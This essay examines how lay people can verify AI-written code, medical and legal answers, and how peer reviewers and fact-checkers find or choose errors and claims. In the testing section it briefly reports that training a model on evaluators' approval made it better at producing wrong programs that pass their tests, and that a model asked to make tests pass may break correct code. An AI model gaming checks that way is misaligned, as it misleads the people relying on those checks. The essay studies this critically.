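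OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken.

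Some tests were too strict, while others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named insufficient checking as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. OpenAI has an interest in explaining why its models fail a test, but this part of the audit also casts doubt on some of their successes.

When a chatbot provides both a program and its tests, a failed test shows only that the two are inconsistent. A non-expert who asks the chatbot to make the test pass may be asking it to break a correct program.

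### Judging a program by using it

In February 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for describing a program to an AI system and accepting the code without reading it. In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 people who do this. A third had no training in programming, a third were novices and a third were professionals.

Non-programmers, novices and professionals all tended to agree that they run the code to see whether it works, with a median answer of 4 on a scale of 5. They also agreed that AI-written code can look right and behave wrongly. But non-programmers agreed more strongly that they give up on debugging because they can't understand the code, with a median answer of 4, compared with 3 for novices and 2 for professionals. About 45% of the professionals reported that they always check the code before using it,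 and the only people who reported never checking it were non-programmers.

These are the participants' own accounts, and professionals may exaggerate how careful they are. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), an earlier review by the same team, drew on 518 first-hand accounts from blogs, forums and similar sources. It found that people often skipped testing or left it to the AI, and that some could build a program but not debug it.

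Anyone can see when a program stops with an error message, but fixing the program may be harder. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) describes a study in which one user pasted 31 error messages in a row back into the AI system without investigating any of them.

*Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) analyzed 86,726 errors in code written by seven language models and found that some programming languages report certain errors when a program runs, while others give no message. For instance, a Python program that asks for the tenth item of a five-item list stops with an error. A C program may carry on with whatever is in that part of the computer's memory, which can also expose private data. The study didn't cover programs that run normally but give a wrong answer, like the leap-year function.

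Consider an invented app in which teachers register pupils for school trips. A teacher trying it out would notice a button that does nothing or a total that is obviously too high. The same teacher could easily miss these faults:

- Anyone who changes a number in the page's web address can read another school's list of pupils.
- A pupil named O'Brien can't register, because the program mistakes the apostrophe for part of a database command.
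- If two teachers edit the list at the same time, the second to save erases the first one's changes.

The first is a security fault, the second affects a rare input and the third loses data. One person entering a few ordinary names would see none of them. The apostrophe fault is also a security risk, because an attacker could type a database command into the name field.

Non-programmers do sometimes succeed. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a woman with a background in educational management and no software development experience who built a real app for managing school trips, working in Romanian. She wrote a specification, tested the result and corrected its bugs, although the AI tool made significant mistakes. Because she knew about school trips, she could judge whether much of the app did what it should. The paper claims that her case "proves" that non-programmers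 can get the apps they need without expert help. One success shows that this is possible, but not how often it happens or whether an app has faults that its users wouldn't notice.

There is little direct evidence about which faults non-programmers miss when they run a program. *Vibe coding* (2025), a study of recorded programming sessions, reports that none of its videos showed a non-programmer. The nearest experiment is *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025), in which ten marketing and sales professionals looked for faults in eight AI-written analyses of sales data. They read explanations and results but neither saw nor ran the code. Every task included a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best performers earned a bonus.

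Participants noticed explicit errors more often than missing steps. One task was to find the best price between $800 and $1,200, and the AI tested only $1,000. Five of the ten participants caught this. Another analysis looked at sudden peaks in sales but ignored holidays. Most participants missed this, even though marketers know that holidays affect sales. No one pointed out useful variables that the AI had left out of its analysis.

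Dividing explanations into steps helped in one case, where eight of nine people in a second group noticed that the AI had tested only one price. The leap-year function's fault is also an omission, but no layout would reveal it because the missing rule was never one of the steps.

### Generated tests, fuzzing and stated properties

A lay evaluator can ask an AI system to write more tests than any person would. This helps cover inputs the evaluator wouldn't have thought of, but the model also has to supply the expected outputs. A model that left the century rule out of a leap-year function may make the same mistake in its tests and expect "true" for 1900.

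*From Benchmark Data To Applicable Program Repair* (Chandramohan, Jancic and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Oracle Labs, part of the software company Oracle, used AI to repair Java programs. A language model wrote a formal specification of what a piece of code should do, and then a patch. In one case the code should have changed "mb" to "m2" at the end of a word but did so at the start. The patch and the specification were both wrong, and none of the available tests distinguished the patch from a correct one. An input such as "mb123" would have exposed the error.

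In another case, a program that read numbers should have stored whole numbers and decimals differently. The relevant tests tried only 4.5, so a patch that stored every number as a decimal passed. The specification contained the same mistake. Specifications were still useful because they led the model to write better tests of unusual cases, but the team concluded that a person has to be available to correct the patch or the specification. People who write their own tests can also be misled. In an experiment by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, training a model on evaluators' approval made it better at writing wrong programs that passed the evaluators' tests.

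Fuzzing doesn't require expected outputs. A fuzzer runs a program on large numbers of random or deliberately strange inputs and checks for crashes. Non-experts can recognize a crash, and fuzzing is good at finding memory errors that attackers could exploit. It would probably find the problem with O'Brien's apostrophe if the app stopped with an error, but it would find nothing wrong with the leap-year function, because that function returns an answer for every year.

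Comparing two programs can find wrong answers as well as crashes, but it requires a second program that is more reliable than the first. PatchDiff compared each patch with the developers' fix. On a subset of 133 patches, it exposed differences in 56, while two standard test generators exposed none. The comparison is unfair to the generators, which produced tests for only 3 and 40 of the patches because of technical problems. People who ask a chatbot for a program also rarely have a correct version to compare it with.

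In property-based testing, which Koen Claessen and John Hughes popularized with their tool QuickCheck in 2000, a person states a property that should hold for every input, and the tool generates many inputs to search for one that violates it. The test can only catch errors that violate the stated property. For example, a leap-year function that wrongly includes 1900 can still satisfy the property that every leap year is divisible by 4.

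| Check | Source of the expected answer | Result for the faulty function |
|---|---|---|
| A few recent years | The user's memory | Passes |
| Fuzzing | A crash counts as failure | Passes |
| Comparison with a reliable calendar program, for random years | The other program | Fails if a year such as 1900 comes up |
| "Every 400 consecutive years include 97 leap years" | Someone who knows the calendar | Fails, because the function gives 100 |
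| "Leap years are always four years apart" | Someone who half remembers the rule | Passes, and a correct function fails |

The last property is the worst because it would lead a user to throw away a correct function and keep the faulty one. A formal proof would cover every input, but it could just as easily prove that the faulty function satisfies this incorrect property.

Lay evaluators can state some properties better than a programmer can, because those properties concern what they want. The teacher knows that a saved pupil must stay on the list and that strangers must not see the list. An AI assistant can turn these requirements into tests and try to violate them. If it finds a violation, the teacher can repeat the steps without reading any code, for example by opening the page in two windows and saving in both. As with a derivation, the assistant's claim that nothing is wrong is much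 weaker evidence.

Other properties take professional knowledge to state correctly. Suppose a non-expert asks for a program that calculates paracetamol doses and states the property that no adult should receive more than 4 g a day. The program could satisfy this in millions of generated tests and still recommend 4 g a day to an adult who weighs 42 kg, for whom that may be too much.

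## Diagnosis, legal application and omissions: where trained judgment decides

The paracetamol program lacks a limit that anyone could find on a drug label. Many medical and legal questions can't be settled by looking something up, even when everyone agrees on the facts. A trained person has to choose what to compare the case with, decide how much each consideration matters, apply words with no exact boundary, such as "reasonable", and notice what an answer leaves out.

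### What a positive test means for one patient

Suppose a woman tests positive for a disease. A chatbot tells her that the test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%, and that she therefore has a 90% chance of having the disease. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. She looks up the test and finds both figures.

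The conclusion doesn't follow from them, because her chance also depends on the disease's prevalence, how common it is among people like her. The table gives the expected results for 1,000 people.

| | Prevalence 1% | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 10 | 100 | 300 |
| Of these, people who test positive | 9 | 90 | 270 |
| People without the disease who test positive | 99 | 90 | 70 |
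| Chance that a person who tests positive has the disease | 9/108 = 8% | 90/180 = 50% | 270/340 = 79% |

A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 0.9/0.1 = 9, just as an expert's agreement multiplies the odds in Goldman's formula. At 1% prevalence, the odds rise from 1:99 to 9:99, or a 1 in 12 chance of disease.

A reader with a calculator can check every number in the table, and one who knows the formula can reject the chatbot's 90%. Choosing the right column is harder. Suppose that 1% of adults in her country have the disease, as do 30% of patients referred to a specialist clinic with her symptom. Both percentages are correct, but neither describes her well, because she has the symptom but it is mild and nobody has referred her. The weight limit on the label settled the matter for paracetamol, but there is no such label here. A doctor would ask how long the symptom has lasted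 and whether relatives have had the disease, examine her, and estimate a figure that probably appears in no publication.

Even the two 90% figures may not hold for her. Researchers often evaluate a new test on clearly ill people and healthy volunteers, two groups that are easy to tell apart. The test may do worse among patients with early disease or with conditions that resemble it.

Doctors usually consider several diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms, a list they call a differential diagnosis. Each new finding makes some of them more likely and others less. Suppose 90% of people with a rare disease get a certain rash, compared with 10% of people with a disease that is 50 times as common. Someone with the rash is still more than five times as likely to have the common disease (50 × 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 5.6), even though a search for the rash would lead straight to the rare one.

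Knowing the probability also doesn't settle what to do. Let B be the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H the harm of treating someone who doesn't. If p is the probability of disease, treatment does more good than harm on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × H, or p > H / (H + B)

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published this threshold for medical decisions in 1975. If the chance of disease is 1 in 12, treatment is worthwhile only if its benefit to a patient who has the disease is more than 11 times its harm to a patient who doesn't. A short course of antibiotics against a dangerous infection might meet that condition, while a major operation might not. A doctor can estimate how likely each outcome is for a particular patient, but the patient knows better than the doctor how much she would mind the side effects.

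### A bicycle in the park

In 1958 the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. He argued that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases. In the penumbra, people can agree on every fact and still have to decide whether the rule applies.

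Someone who asks a chatbot whether they can cycle in a park that bans vehicles can read the rule at the gate. They can also check that the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty, defines a cycle as a type of vehicle. But the treaty covers road traffic. To decide whether the park's ban includes bicycles, a lawyer would ask what the rule is meant to prevent, such as noise or danger to children, and how courts have read similar rules.

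The American legal scholar Lon Fuller replied to Hart that year with the example of a working military truck that local patriots want to put on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is as clearly a vehicle as a car, yet few people would think the rule was meant to keep out a monument. Fuller concluded that readers rely on a rule's purpose even when its words seem plain. Frederick Schauer later defended Hart, arguing that a rule's plain words can cover a case even if the result is silly, and that following them anyway is part of what it means to have rules.

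This dispute affects how much law a lay evaluator can check. If Hart and Schauer are right, a careful reader can settle the clear cases from the text, and most everyday questions may be clear cases. On Fuller's view, the reader will sometimes get even the clear cases wrong. The deadline for appealing against a federal agency is close to what Hart calls the core, because a reader who has found the right paragraph usually only has to identify the parties and count the days.

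Negligence law is at the other extreme. It generally requires people to take reasonable care, and a chatbot can quote that standard accurately without bringing the reader much closer to an answer. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a more exact test in a case about a barge that broke loose while nobody was aboard. Under his test, a person is negligent for not taking a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause.

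Suppose a shop could have prevented a customer's fall by paying an extra employee $60 to keep the floor dry on a rainy afternoon, and the fall cost the customer $20,000. If the chance of such a fall was 1 in 200, the expected loss was $100, more than the $60, so the shop was negligent. If the chance was 1 in 1,000, the expected loss was $20 and the shop wasn't negligent. The multiplication is easy to check, but the probability depends on which afternoons, floors and customers count as comparable, just as the woman's chance of disease depended on her comparison group.

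Few courts expect anyone to do this arithmetic. In the United States a jury usually decides whether the shop took reasonable care, so even a good lawyer can only predict the result. The lawyer's prediction is still more reliable than a lay reader's, because the lawyer knows how similar cases ended and which details changed the outcome.

### What the answer never mentions

A 72-year-old smoker tells a chatbot about a sudden pain in his left side that spreads toward his groin. The chatbot replies that this is typical of a kidney stone, that most small stones pass without surgery, and that painkillers can help in the meantime. He confirms all three statements on reliable medical websites.

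The reply doesn't mention his aorta, the body's main artery. In older men, especially those who have smoked, the part that runs through the abdomen can bulge and eventually leak. The leak can cause the same pain as a kidney stone and can kill within hours. A doctor who sees an older man with what looks like a first kidney stone should consider this and can check for a bulge with an ultrasound scan. The man can't find this omission by looking up what the chatbot told him.

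He could search for other causes of the pain instead. That would probably give him a list that includes kidney infection, shingles, a strained muscle and the aneurysm, as doctors call the bulge. A good list would mark the aneurysm as an emergency. But every answer leaves out nearly everything that could be said, and most omissions don't matter. To tell which ones do, he would need much of the knowledge he was hoping to get from the chatbot.

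AI systems have the same difficulty when they judge explanations without an expert's guidance. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedThink-Bench, a test of 500 difficult medical questions. Two physicians independently wrote out the reasoning steps that lead to each answer, and a third resolved disagreements. Twelve models then answered the questions and explained their answers. Medical experts scored each explanation by the share of necessary steps it contained, and the models' averages ranged from 0.45 to 0.76.

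Zhou and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, score the explanations in two ways. When it checked them against the physicians' list of steps, the evaluated models averaged 0.48 to 0.77, close to the experts' scores, and its scores for individual answers correlated with the experts' at 0.68 to 0.87. When it had to determine the necessary steps itself, the averages rose to between 0.82 and 0.91, but its scores for individual answers had little or no relation to the experts', with correlations of 0.01 to 0.27.

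This is probably because a judge without a list infers what is necessary partly from the explanation it is checking. A stronger judge than GPT-4o-mini might identify more of the missing steps. Still, the checking depended heavily on the physicians who wrote the lists, since even a weak judge could find most of the gaps when it had one.

Asking the chatbot to review its own reply may not help much either. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested whether ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, agreed with their own earlier work. For instance, a model might write an example of a concept and then judge whether the example was valid. The models that agreed with themselves more often also tended to reproduce more mistakes from a collection of medical errors confirmed by physicians, even after the researchers accounted for performance on ordinary tests. Ten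 models are too few to show that consistency causes mistakes, but the finding suggests that a model's approval of its own advice is weak evidence that nothing is missing.

### Right answers by wrong reasoning

A correct diagnosis can rest on faulty reasoning, as can a correct answer to a mathematics problem. *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happened with GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could interpret images. The model took 207 picture quizzes from the New England Journal of Medicine and answered 81.6% of them correctly. Physicians answering questions in their own specialties from memory scored 77.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

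The physicians then read GPT-4V's explanations alongside the journal's official ones. They found a flaw in 35.5% of the explanations that ended in a correct answer. The most common flaw was in describing the images (27.2% of correct answers), followed by flawed reasoning (12.4%) and mistakes in medical knowledge (8.9%). Some answers had more than one kind of flaw.

A lay evaluator could have caught some of these errors, such as GPT-4V describing three CT scans when the question showed only two. Another error was harder to catch. GPT-4V chose the right diagnosis for a patient whose pupils narrowed in response to near objects but not to light, but it gave no sound reason for ruling out Argyll Robertson pupil, which has the same sign but a very different cause, classically syphilis. A reader who looked up the chosen diagnosis would have found that it fit the patient, and would have needed to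 know about the other condition to see that the explanation was incomplete.

Jin and colleagues also let the physicians use outside sources, and their score rose from 77.8% to 95.2%. The non-experts in GPQA did little better than guessing even with web access. The two tests are too different for a direct comparison, but searching seems to help most when people already know what to look for. In specialties where the physician answered more questions correctly, the physician tended to find more flaws in GPT-4V's explanations. This is only suggestive, because each of the nine specialties had one physician and a different set of questions.

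MedThink-Bench shows a similar gap between answers and explanations in more recent models. OpenAI's o3 answered the most questions correctly, 69.2%, but experts gave higher marks for reasoning to Google's MedGemma-27B, which answered only 38.4% correctly. The scoring may explain part of this gap, because experts counted the necessary steps in each explanation and could not subtract points for false ones, which favored long explanations. Still, Zhou and colleagues report correct answers with flawed reasoning and wrong answers with partly sound reasoning.

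The preprint by Zhou and colleagues includes a full example of the latter. A stroke patient who has spent a week in hospital develops a fever, a cough and a new shadow on his chest X-ray. The question asks for the bacterium most likely to be the cause. Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, correctly concluded that he had a bacterial infection, probably pneumonia caught in hospital. It then noted that *Streptococcus pneumoniae* can cause this kind of pneumonia, and chose it. The physicians' answer was *Staphylococcus aureus*, which they consider the most common cause in patients like him. A search would confirm what Llama wrote about *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, but Llama never compared it with other bacteria, as the question required.

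Llama also called the patient's white blood cell count of 8,900 slightly elevated, but a reader could look up the usual adult range and see that the count falls within it. The physicians classified the pneumonia as early-onset, but a common convention uses that term only for the first four days in hospital, and this patient had been there for a week. Pneumonia that starts later often has different causes, so the reference reasoning is also open to question, though most lay evaluators wouldn't know to question it.

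Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025), in *Medical Reasoning in LLMs*, took a closer look at a single model, DeepSeek R1. It answered 93 of 100 questions from medical licensing exams correctly, and a clinician on the team analyzed its reasoning on the seven it got wrong. One of the seven was a factual mix-up about the speed of an enzyme, which a search could have exposed. Others would have been harder to catch:

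- For a patient whose leg had suddenly lost its blood supply, R1 identified the condition, its likely cause and the need for urgent surgery. It skipped the step that should have come first, which was giving the blood thinner heparin.
- For a newborn who was vomiting bile, R1 settled on a complete blockage of the bowel, though the symptoms had started three weeks after birth, too late for that diagnosis.
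- For a skin disease that causes blisters in sunlight, R1 recommended a drug that Moëll and colleagues themselves call an alternative first-line treatment. The expected answer was to draw blood regularly. R1 had given too much weight to one normal iron test.

A search would confirm that surgery treats a blocked leg artery and that the recommended drug treats the skin disease. The errors were in the order of the steps and the weight given to one test result. Because the analysis centered on the seven wrong answers, it can't show how often R1 reached the other 93 answers through faulty reasoning.

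In another study, *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Ferrazzi, Soroa and Agerri, 2025), eleven doctors reviewed 75 machine-written explanations in English, Italian and Spanish. They found that the main weakness was limited medical knowledge, ahead of bad logic. If that is generally true, lay evaluators with a search engine should be able to catch more errors than the other studies suggest, because they can look up the missing knowledge.

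However, the reviewed explanations often overlooked how a patient's characteristics affected a condition, overemphasized isolated details or misapplied standard diagnostic procedures. Ferrazzi and colleagues class these as failures to integrate clinical information, and a reader can't use a search engine to find out which details of a patient's history should have changed the conclusion. The study reports no percentages and used small models, so it doesn't show how common each problem is in leading systems. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) still describes a gap between models' strong results on specialty exams and their weaker complex reasoning.

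None of these studies had lay people judge the same explanations. They show that trained people find flaws in the explanations given for correct answers, but not how many of those flaws lay people would have found.

### Errors that experts miss

One objection to relying on trained judgment is that trained people also disagree and overlook errors. Jin and colleagues had a second set of internal medicine physicians grade 34 of GPT-4V's answers. Agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.70 on whether the reasoning was correct, but only 0.47 on the image descriptions. Experiments on peer review, in which specialists assess a paper before a journal publishes it, support the objection more strongly.

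For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), Fiona Godlee and colleagues inserted eight errors into a paper that a medical journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who responded commented on an average of two of the errors. Neither hiding the authors' names nor requiring reviewers to sign their reports increased that number.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, used the same approach on a larger scale with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, another medical journal. They inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They most often caught biased randomization, a fault in how researchers assigned patients to treatment groups. More than 60% of reviewers who recommended rejecting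 a paper noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

Some of the reviewers received short training between the first and second papers. They then found an average of about three major errors, compared with 2.13 for untrained reviewers. This advantage had disappeared six months later. Although the untrained reviewers named only about a quarter of the major errors, 76% of them correctly recommended rejection. Some may have noticed more errors but stopped writing once they had enough to reject the paper, so the averages could understate what they saw.

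Researchers have run similar tests outside medicine. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist, described one in an October 2025 talk reported by The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2025). His team gave reviewers for leading machine-learning conferences three papers, one with a blatant error and another with a less obvious one.

These experiments are good evidence that an answer approved by an expert can still contain serious errors. They are much weaker evidence that lay people would do as well as experts, because none of the medical experiments included lay reviewers. Experts can also miss errors they are able to recognize. A BMJ reviewer who missed the biased randomization would probably see the problem once someone pointed it out, whereas many lay readers would first need an explanation of why it matters how patients are assigned to groups. The experimenters themselves needed training to know what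 counts as an error before they could plant one.

Several reviewers usually catch more errors than one. If each reviewer independently had a 30% chance of catching each major error, roughly the rate in Schroter's study, three reviewers would catch 1 − 0.7³ = 66% of them, and five would catch 83%. In practice reviewers tend to notice the same conspicuous errors, so the figures would be lower. More reviewers do little to catch a mistake that most of their field makes.

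## How journalists decide which claims to check

Unlike the peer reviewers in Godlee's and Schroter's experiments, fact-checkers at news organizations usually aren't specialists in the subjects they check. They check claims about medicine, law and the economy with public records, search tools and calls to specialists. They face far more claims than they can check, and several organizations have published their rules for choosing among them.

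### Checkable claims and important claims

Fact-checkers call a claim check-worthy if it is both possible to check and important enough to check. A claim can meet only one of these conditions. Ni and colleagues give examples from tweets about COVID-19 that other researchers had labeled. One tweet reported that Italy's prime minister had announced a national lockdown, which anyone could have verified, but the labelers marked it as not check-worthy. Another accused Democrats and the media of using the virus to scare people, and the labelers marked it as check-worthy even though no record could show what the accused intended.

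Whether someone can check a claim depends mostly on its wording and the available records. In *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers*, Nakov, Corney and colleagues (2021) note that many governments choose not to publish reliable statistics, and that even finding out whether a claim is checkable often takes effort.

Importance also depends on the audience and the moment. Ni and colleagues give the example of the statement that human-induced climate change is an immediate and severe threat, which a climate scientist may find self-evident but a skeptic may want checked. In *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models*, Allein and Moens (2020) define check-worthiness as relative to place, time and context, and doubt that it is a suitable filter for programs that search for claims.

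### Selection rules at three organizations

PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, considers five questions about a statement:

- Does it rest on a verifiable fact?
- Does it leave an impression that may be misleading?
- Is it significant, and not just a slip of the tongue?
- Are other people likely to repeat it?
- Would a typical person wonder whether it is true?

Only the first is about whether PolitiFact can check the statement, and it excludes opinions. The second goes beyond the speaker's literal words, because a true fact can leave a false impression. The last means PolitiFact has less reason to check a claim that nobody would believe. According to RJI, a journalism institute, fact-checkers generally give less priority to claims that are obviously false to the average person.

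FactCheck.org, another American site, looks for factual statements that might be wrong and asks the speaker for evidence, according to Allein and Moens. If the evidence holds up, the site does not publish a check. Its published checks therefore mostly cover claims that failed, and a reader can't tell whether an unmentioned claim passed or the site never looked at it.

The British charity Full Fact gives priority to claims that could harm people's lives. *How we fact check* adds that the charity bases its main topics on polls about which issues worry the public. It is also more likely to check a claim made by the prime minister on national radio than one made by a councillor on a local station (Full Fact, 2025). It also favors errors that people keep repeating. Its staff have seen well over 50 instances of politicians and journalists confusing the number of patients on National Health Service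 waiting lists with the number of cases, which differs because one patient can be waiting for several treatments.

*Spotting the harmful needles in the haystack* (Cunliffe-Jones and Dudfield, 2025), an article for the journalism institute Poynter, describes how Full Fact chooses which claims to check. In July 2025, its AI tools found an average of 240,437 items a day that it or one of a dozen partner organizations could possibly check. The tools then removed more than 99% of these as opinions, predictions, repeated claims or topics too abstract to have much effect. Staff chose from the several dozen that remained, and they write at most ten full fact-checks a day.

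Cunliffe-Jones and Dudfield also surveyed 70 fact-checking organizations about how they choose claims. Potential for specific harm influenced the choice at 93% of them, audience size at 83% and the speaker's influence at 81%. Fewer (71%) mentioned whether the claim was feasible to check, perhaps because many take that for granted by the time they compare claims.

Harm is hard to predict, so Cunliffe-Jones (2026) proposes three questions in *Fact checking what matters*. Would people who believed the claim misunderstand something substantial? Do enough people believe it to cause a specific harm? Do those people have the means and the motive to act on it? If a report names the wrong type of plane in a crash, the answer to the first question is no, because readers still learn that a plane crashed and how many people died.

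In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) applied this model to 112 of Full Fact's published checks, all involving content that AI had, or might have, made or altered. They judged that 66 of the claims had little or no potential for specific harm. Either Full Fact had other reasons to check those claims, such as their value as examples, or harm is hard to judge in advance. The result also depends on the model, which one of the researchers designed, and he acknowledges that getting different users to apply it consistently is a challenge.

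### Seven kinds of sentence

During the 2015 British election, Full Fact defined a claim as "an assertion about the world that can be checked". Its staff found this too vague for volunteers looking for claims in the media. *Towards Automated Factchecking* (Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues, 2018) describes the replacement, which Full Fact developed with university researchers. Eighty volunteers read sentences from the subtitles of four British political television shows and put each into one of seven categories. They did not judge how important the claims were, which the team wanted to leave to fact-checkers.

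The team then tried two ways of reducing the seven categories to two, "claim" and "not a claim". The shares below are for the 4,080 sentences on which most volunteers agreed.

| Category | Example | Share | Narrow version | Adopted version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal experience | "I can't save for a deposit" | 3.0% | Left out | Not a claim |
| Quantity, past or present | "Free schools are outperforming state schools" | 9.9% | Claim | Claim |
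| Correlation or causation | "Tetanus vaccine causes infertility" | 2.6% | Not a claim | Claim |
| Laws or rules | How many children one adult may look after | 1.9% | Not a claim | Claim |
| Prediction | School funding will have fallen 5% by 2019 | 4.4% | Left out | Claim |
| Other | Quotes, voting records, expressions of support | 23.3% | Not a claim | Not a claim |
| Not a claim | "What do you think?" | 54.8% | Not a claim | Not a claim |

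Claims about personal experience, such as what time a speaker woke up that morning, are excluded because public information can't confirm them. The "other" category includes many checkable statements, such as those about how a politician voted. But volunteers often disagreed about what belonged in it, and Full Fact seldom writes about such claims.

Predictions count as claims in the adopted version, although their outcomes aren't yet known. Full Fact's staff wanted a program that missed as few claims as possible, and a person could discard the unwanted ones later. By 2025, according to Cunliffe-Jones and Dudfield, Full Fact's tools were discarding predictions before staff saw them.

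The scheme also includes causal claims, though some are much harder to check than others. A reader can refute the claim about the tetanus vaccine by looking up the medical consensus. To check another of the scheme's examples, that grammar schools don't aid social mobility, a reader would need to know how researchers separate the effect of a school from the effect of its pupils' families.

The program that Konstantinovskiy and colleagues trained on these labels was best at finding claims about quantities. When it had to name a claim's category, it found 79% of these but only 13% of the causal claims and 4% of the claims about laws. More data might have narrowed the gap, since the program had only 107 causal claims and 78 claims about laws to learn from.

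ClaimBuster, an earlier system for American presidential debates, uses three labels: non-factual, unimportant factual and check-worthy factual. Its labelers chose between the last two by considering whether the public would want to know if the sentence was true. AFaCTA, a system by Ni and colleagues, goes further than Full Fact in leaving out importance, and labels only whether a sentence contains a verifiable fact. Adding "I believe" to the claim that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID doesn't change the label, because the sentence still includes the claim about the drug.

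Ni and colleagues define an opinion as a judgment that someone draws from facts. In Toulmin's terms, a fact-checker can therefore verify the facts of an argument while its conclusion remains an opinion. AFaCTA labels a sentence that contains both a fact and an opinion as a factual claim. This label shows that the sentence contains something to verify, but not that the verified facts support the opinion.

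### How often selectors agree

Konstantinovskiy and colleagues measured agreement among volunteers with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as Cohen's kappa. Alpha was 0.46 for the seven categories, 0.53 for the adopted version and 0.70 for the narrow version, which counts only quantities as claims. Volunteers recognized quantities more consistently than claims in general.

People also disagree about how many claims a sentence contains. In *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (Goldin, Wigderson and colleagues, 2025), three people labeled the same 100 sentences from Israel's parliament and identified the same set of claims in only 65.

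The share of sentences judged important depends heavily on how researchers collect the judgments. In a ClaimBuster dataset of 20,617 debate sentences, labelers marked 24% as check-worthy. In another dataset of 8,946 sentences from debates and Donald Trump's speeches, a sentence was check-worthy only if FactCheck.org had published a check of it, and 3% qualified. Labelers can mark any number of sentences as important, without the limits on staff time that restrict how much FactCheck.org can publish.

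A third dataset, described by Allein and Moens, combines nine organizations' choices of which sentences to check in four debates from the 2016 American campaign. Of 880 sentences, which appear to be those that at least one organization picked, only one was picked by all nine. Twelve were picked by seven organizations, and 97 by four.

Although their lists overlapped little, the organizations agreed far more often than chance would predict. If each had picked 5% of the dataset's 5,415 sentences at random, only three or four sentences would have been picked by four or more organizations. As Nakov and colleagues point out, an organization may also skip a sentence it considers worth checking because it lacks the time. Or it may have checked the same claim when the speaker made it earlier. The figures show that a reader can't treat one organization's list as the set of claims that mattered in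 a debate, but not that the organizations would have disagreed about whether a given claim was true.

### A figure, a cause and a forecast in one sentence

Suppose that in January 2026 a minister says, "Our tax cut has put 300,000 more people in work, and by 2029 it will be a million." The cut took effect in January 2024. The minister's statement combines a statistic, a causal claim and a forecast.

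A volunteer choosing one of Full Fact's seven categories for the sentence could reasonably pick quantity, causation or prediction. In the adopted version, the sentence counts as a claim under all three. In the narrow version, it counts as a claim under quantity but not under causation, and is left out of the data under prediction.

A fact-checker would start with the statistic. The national statistics office reports that employment rose from 30.0 million to 30.3 million, so the figure is right. Anyone could confirm this in a few minutes.

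The causal claim depends on what employment would have been without the tax cut, which no table records. The fact-checker can still look up population growth. Suppose the working-age population also grew by 1% over the two years. If the share of people in work had stayed the same, employment would have risen by 1% of 30.0 million, or 300,000. The figures are therefore consistent with a tax cut that had no effect, but also with one that prevented a fall in employment during a weak year. Economists might compare the country with similar ones that didn't cut taxes, but they could disagree about which countries are similar.

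For the forecast to come true, employment must rise by another 700,000 in three years, or about 233,000 a year, compared with 150,000 a year so far. A fact-checker can point this out and ask what the million figure is based on. If the minister cites a published forecast, the fact-checker can confirm that it exists and what it assumes, but can't check the prediction itself until 2029. Even if a million more people are working by then, it will still be an open question what caused the increase.

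Forecasts often reach fact-checkers as statements about what experts expect. Allein and Moens quote a sentence from the 2016 campaign in which Hillary Clinton said that independent experts expected her opponent's tax plan to eliminate 3.5 million jobs. Their dataset labels the sentence as check-worthy. A fact-checker could look up whether the experts had published that estimate, but not whether the jobs would disappear.

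The minister's whole sentence is harder to rate than its parts. A fact-checker who rates only the figure would call it true. One who asks, as PolitiFact does, whether the sentence leaves a misleading impression might call it half true or misleading, because it credits the tax cut without evidence. The two could publish different verdicts even if they agreed on every number and on what remains unknown.

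### The dispute over what fact-checkers can rate

Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, object to giving a single verdict on a statement that contains several facts and to rating predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the event. They argue that both practices assume facts are unambiguous and leave no room for genuine political debate. A fact-checker who assumes this will see a politician's different reading of the evidence as a lie.

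Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied to Uscinski and Butler's (2013) criticism of fact-checking that they had drawn examples from outlets that don't check facts regularly or consistently, and had not measured how common the faults were. Her own study found a high level of consistency in fact-checking, and she argued that the practice has an important role as long as unambiguous deception continues.

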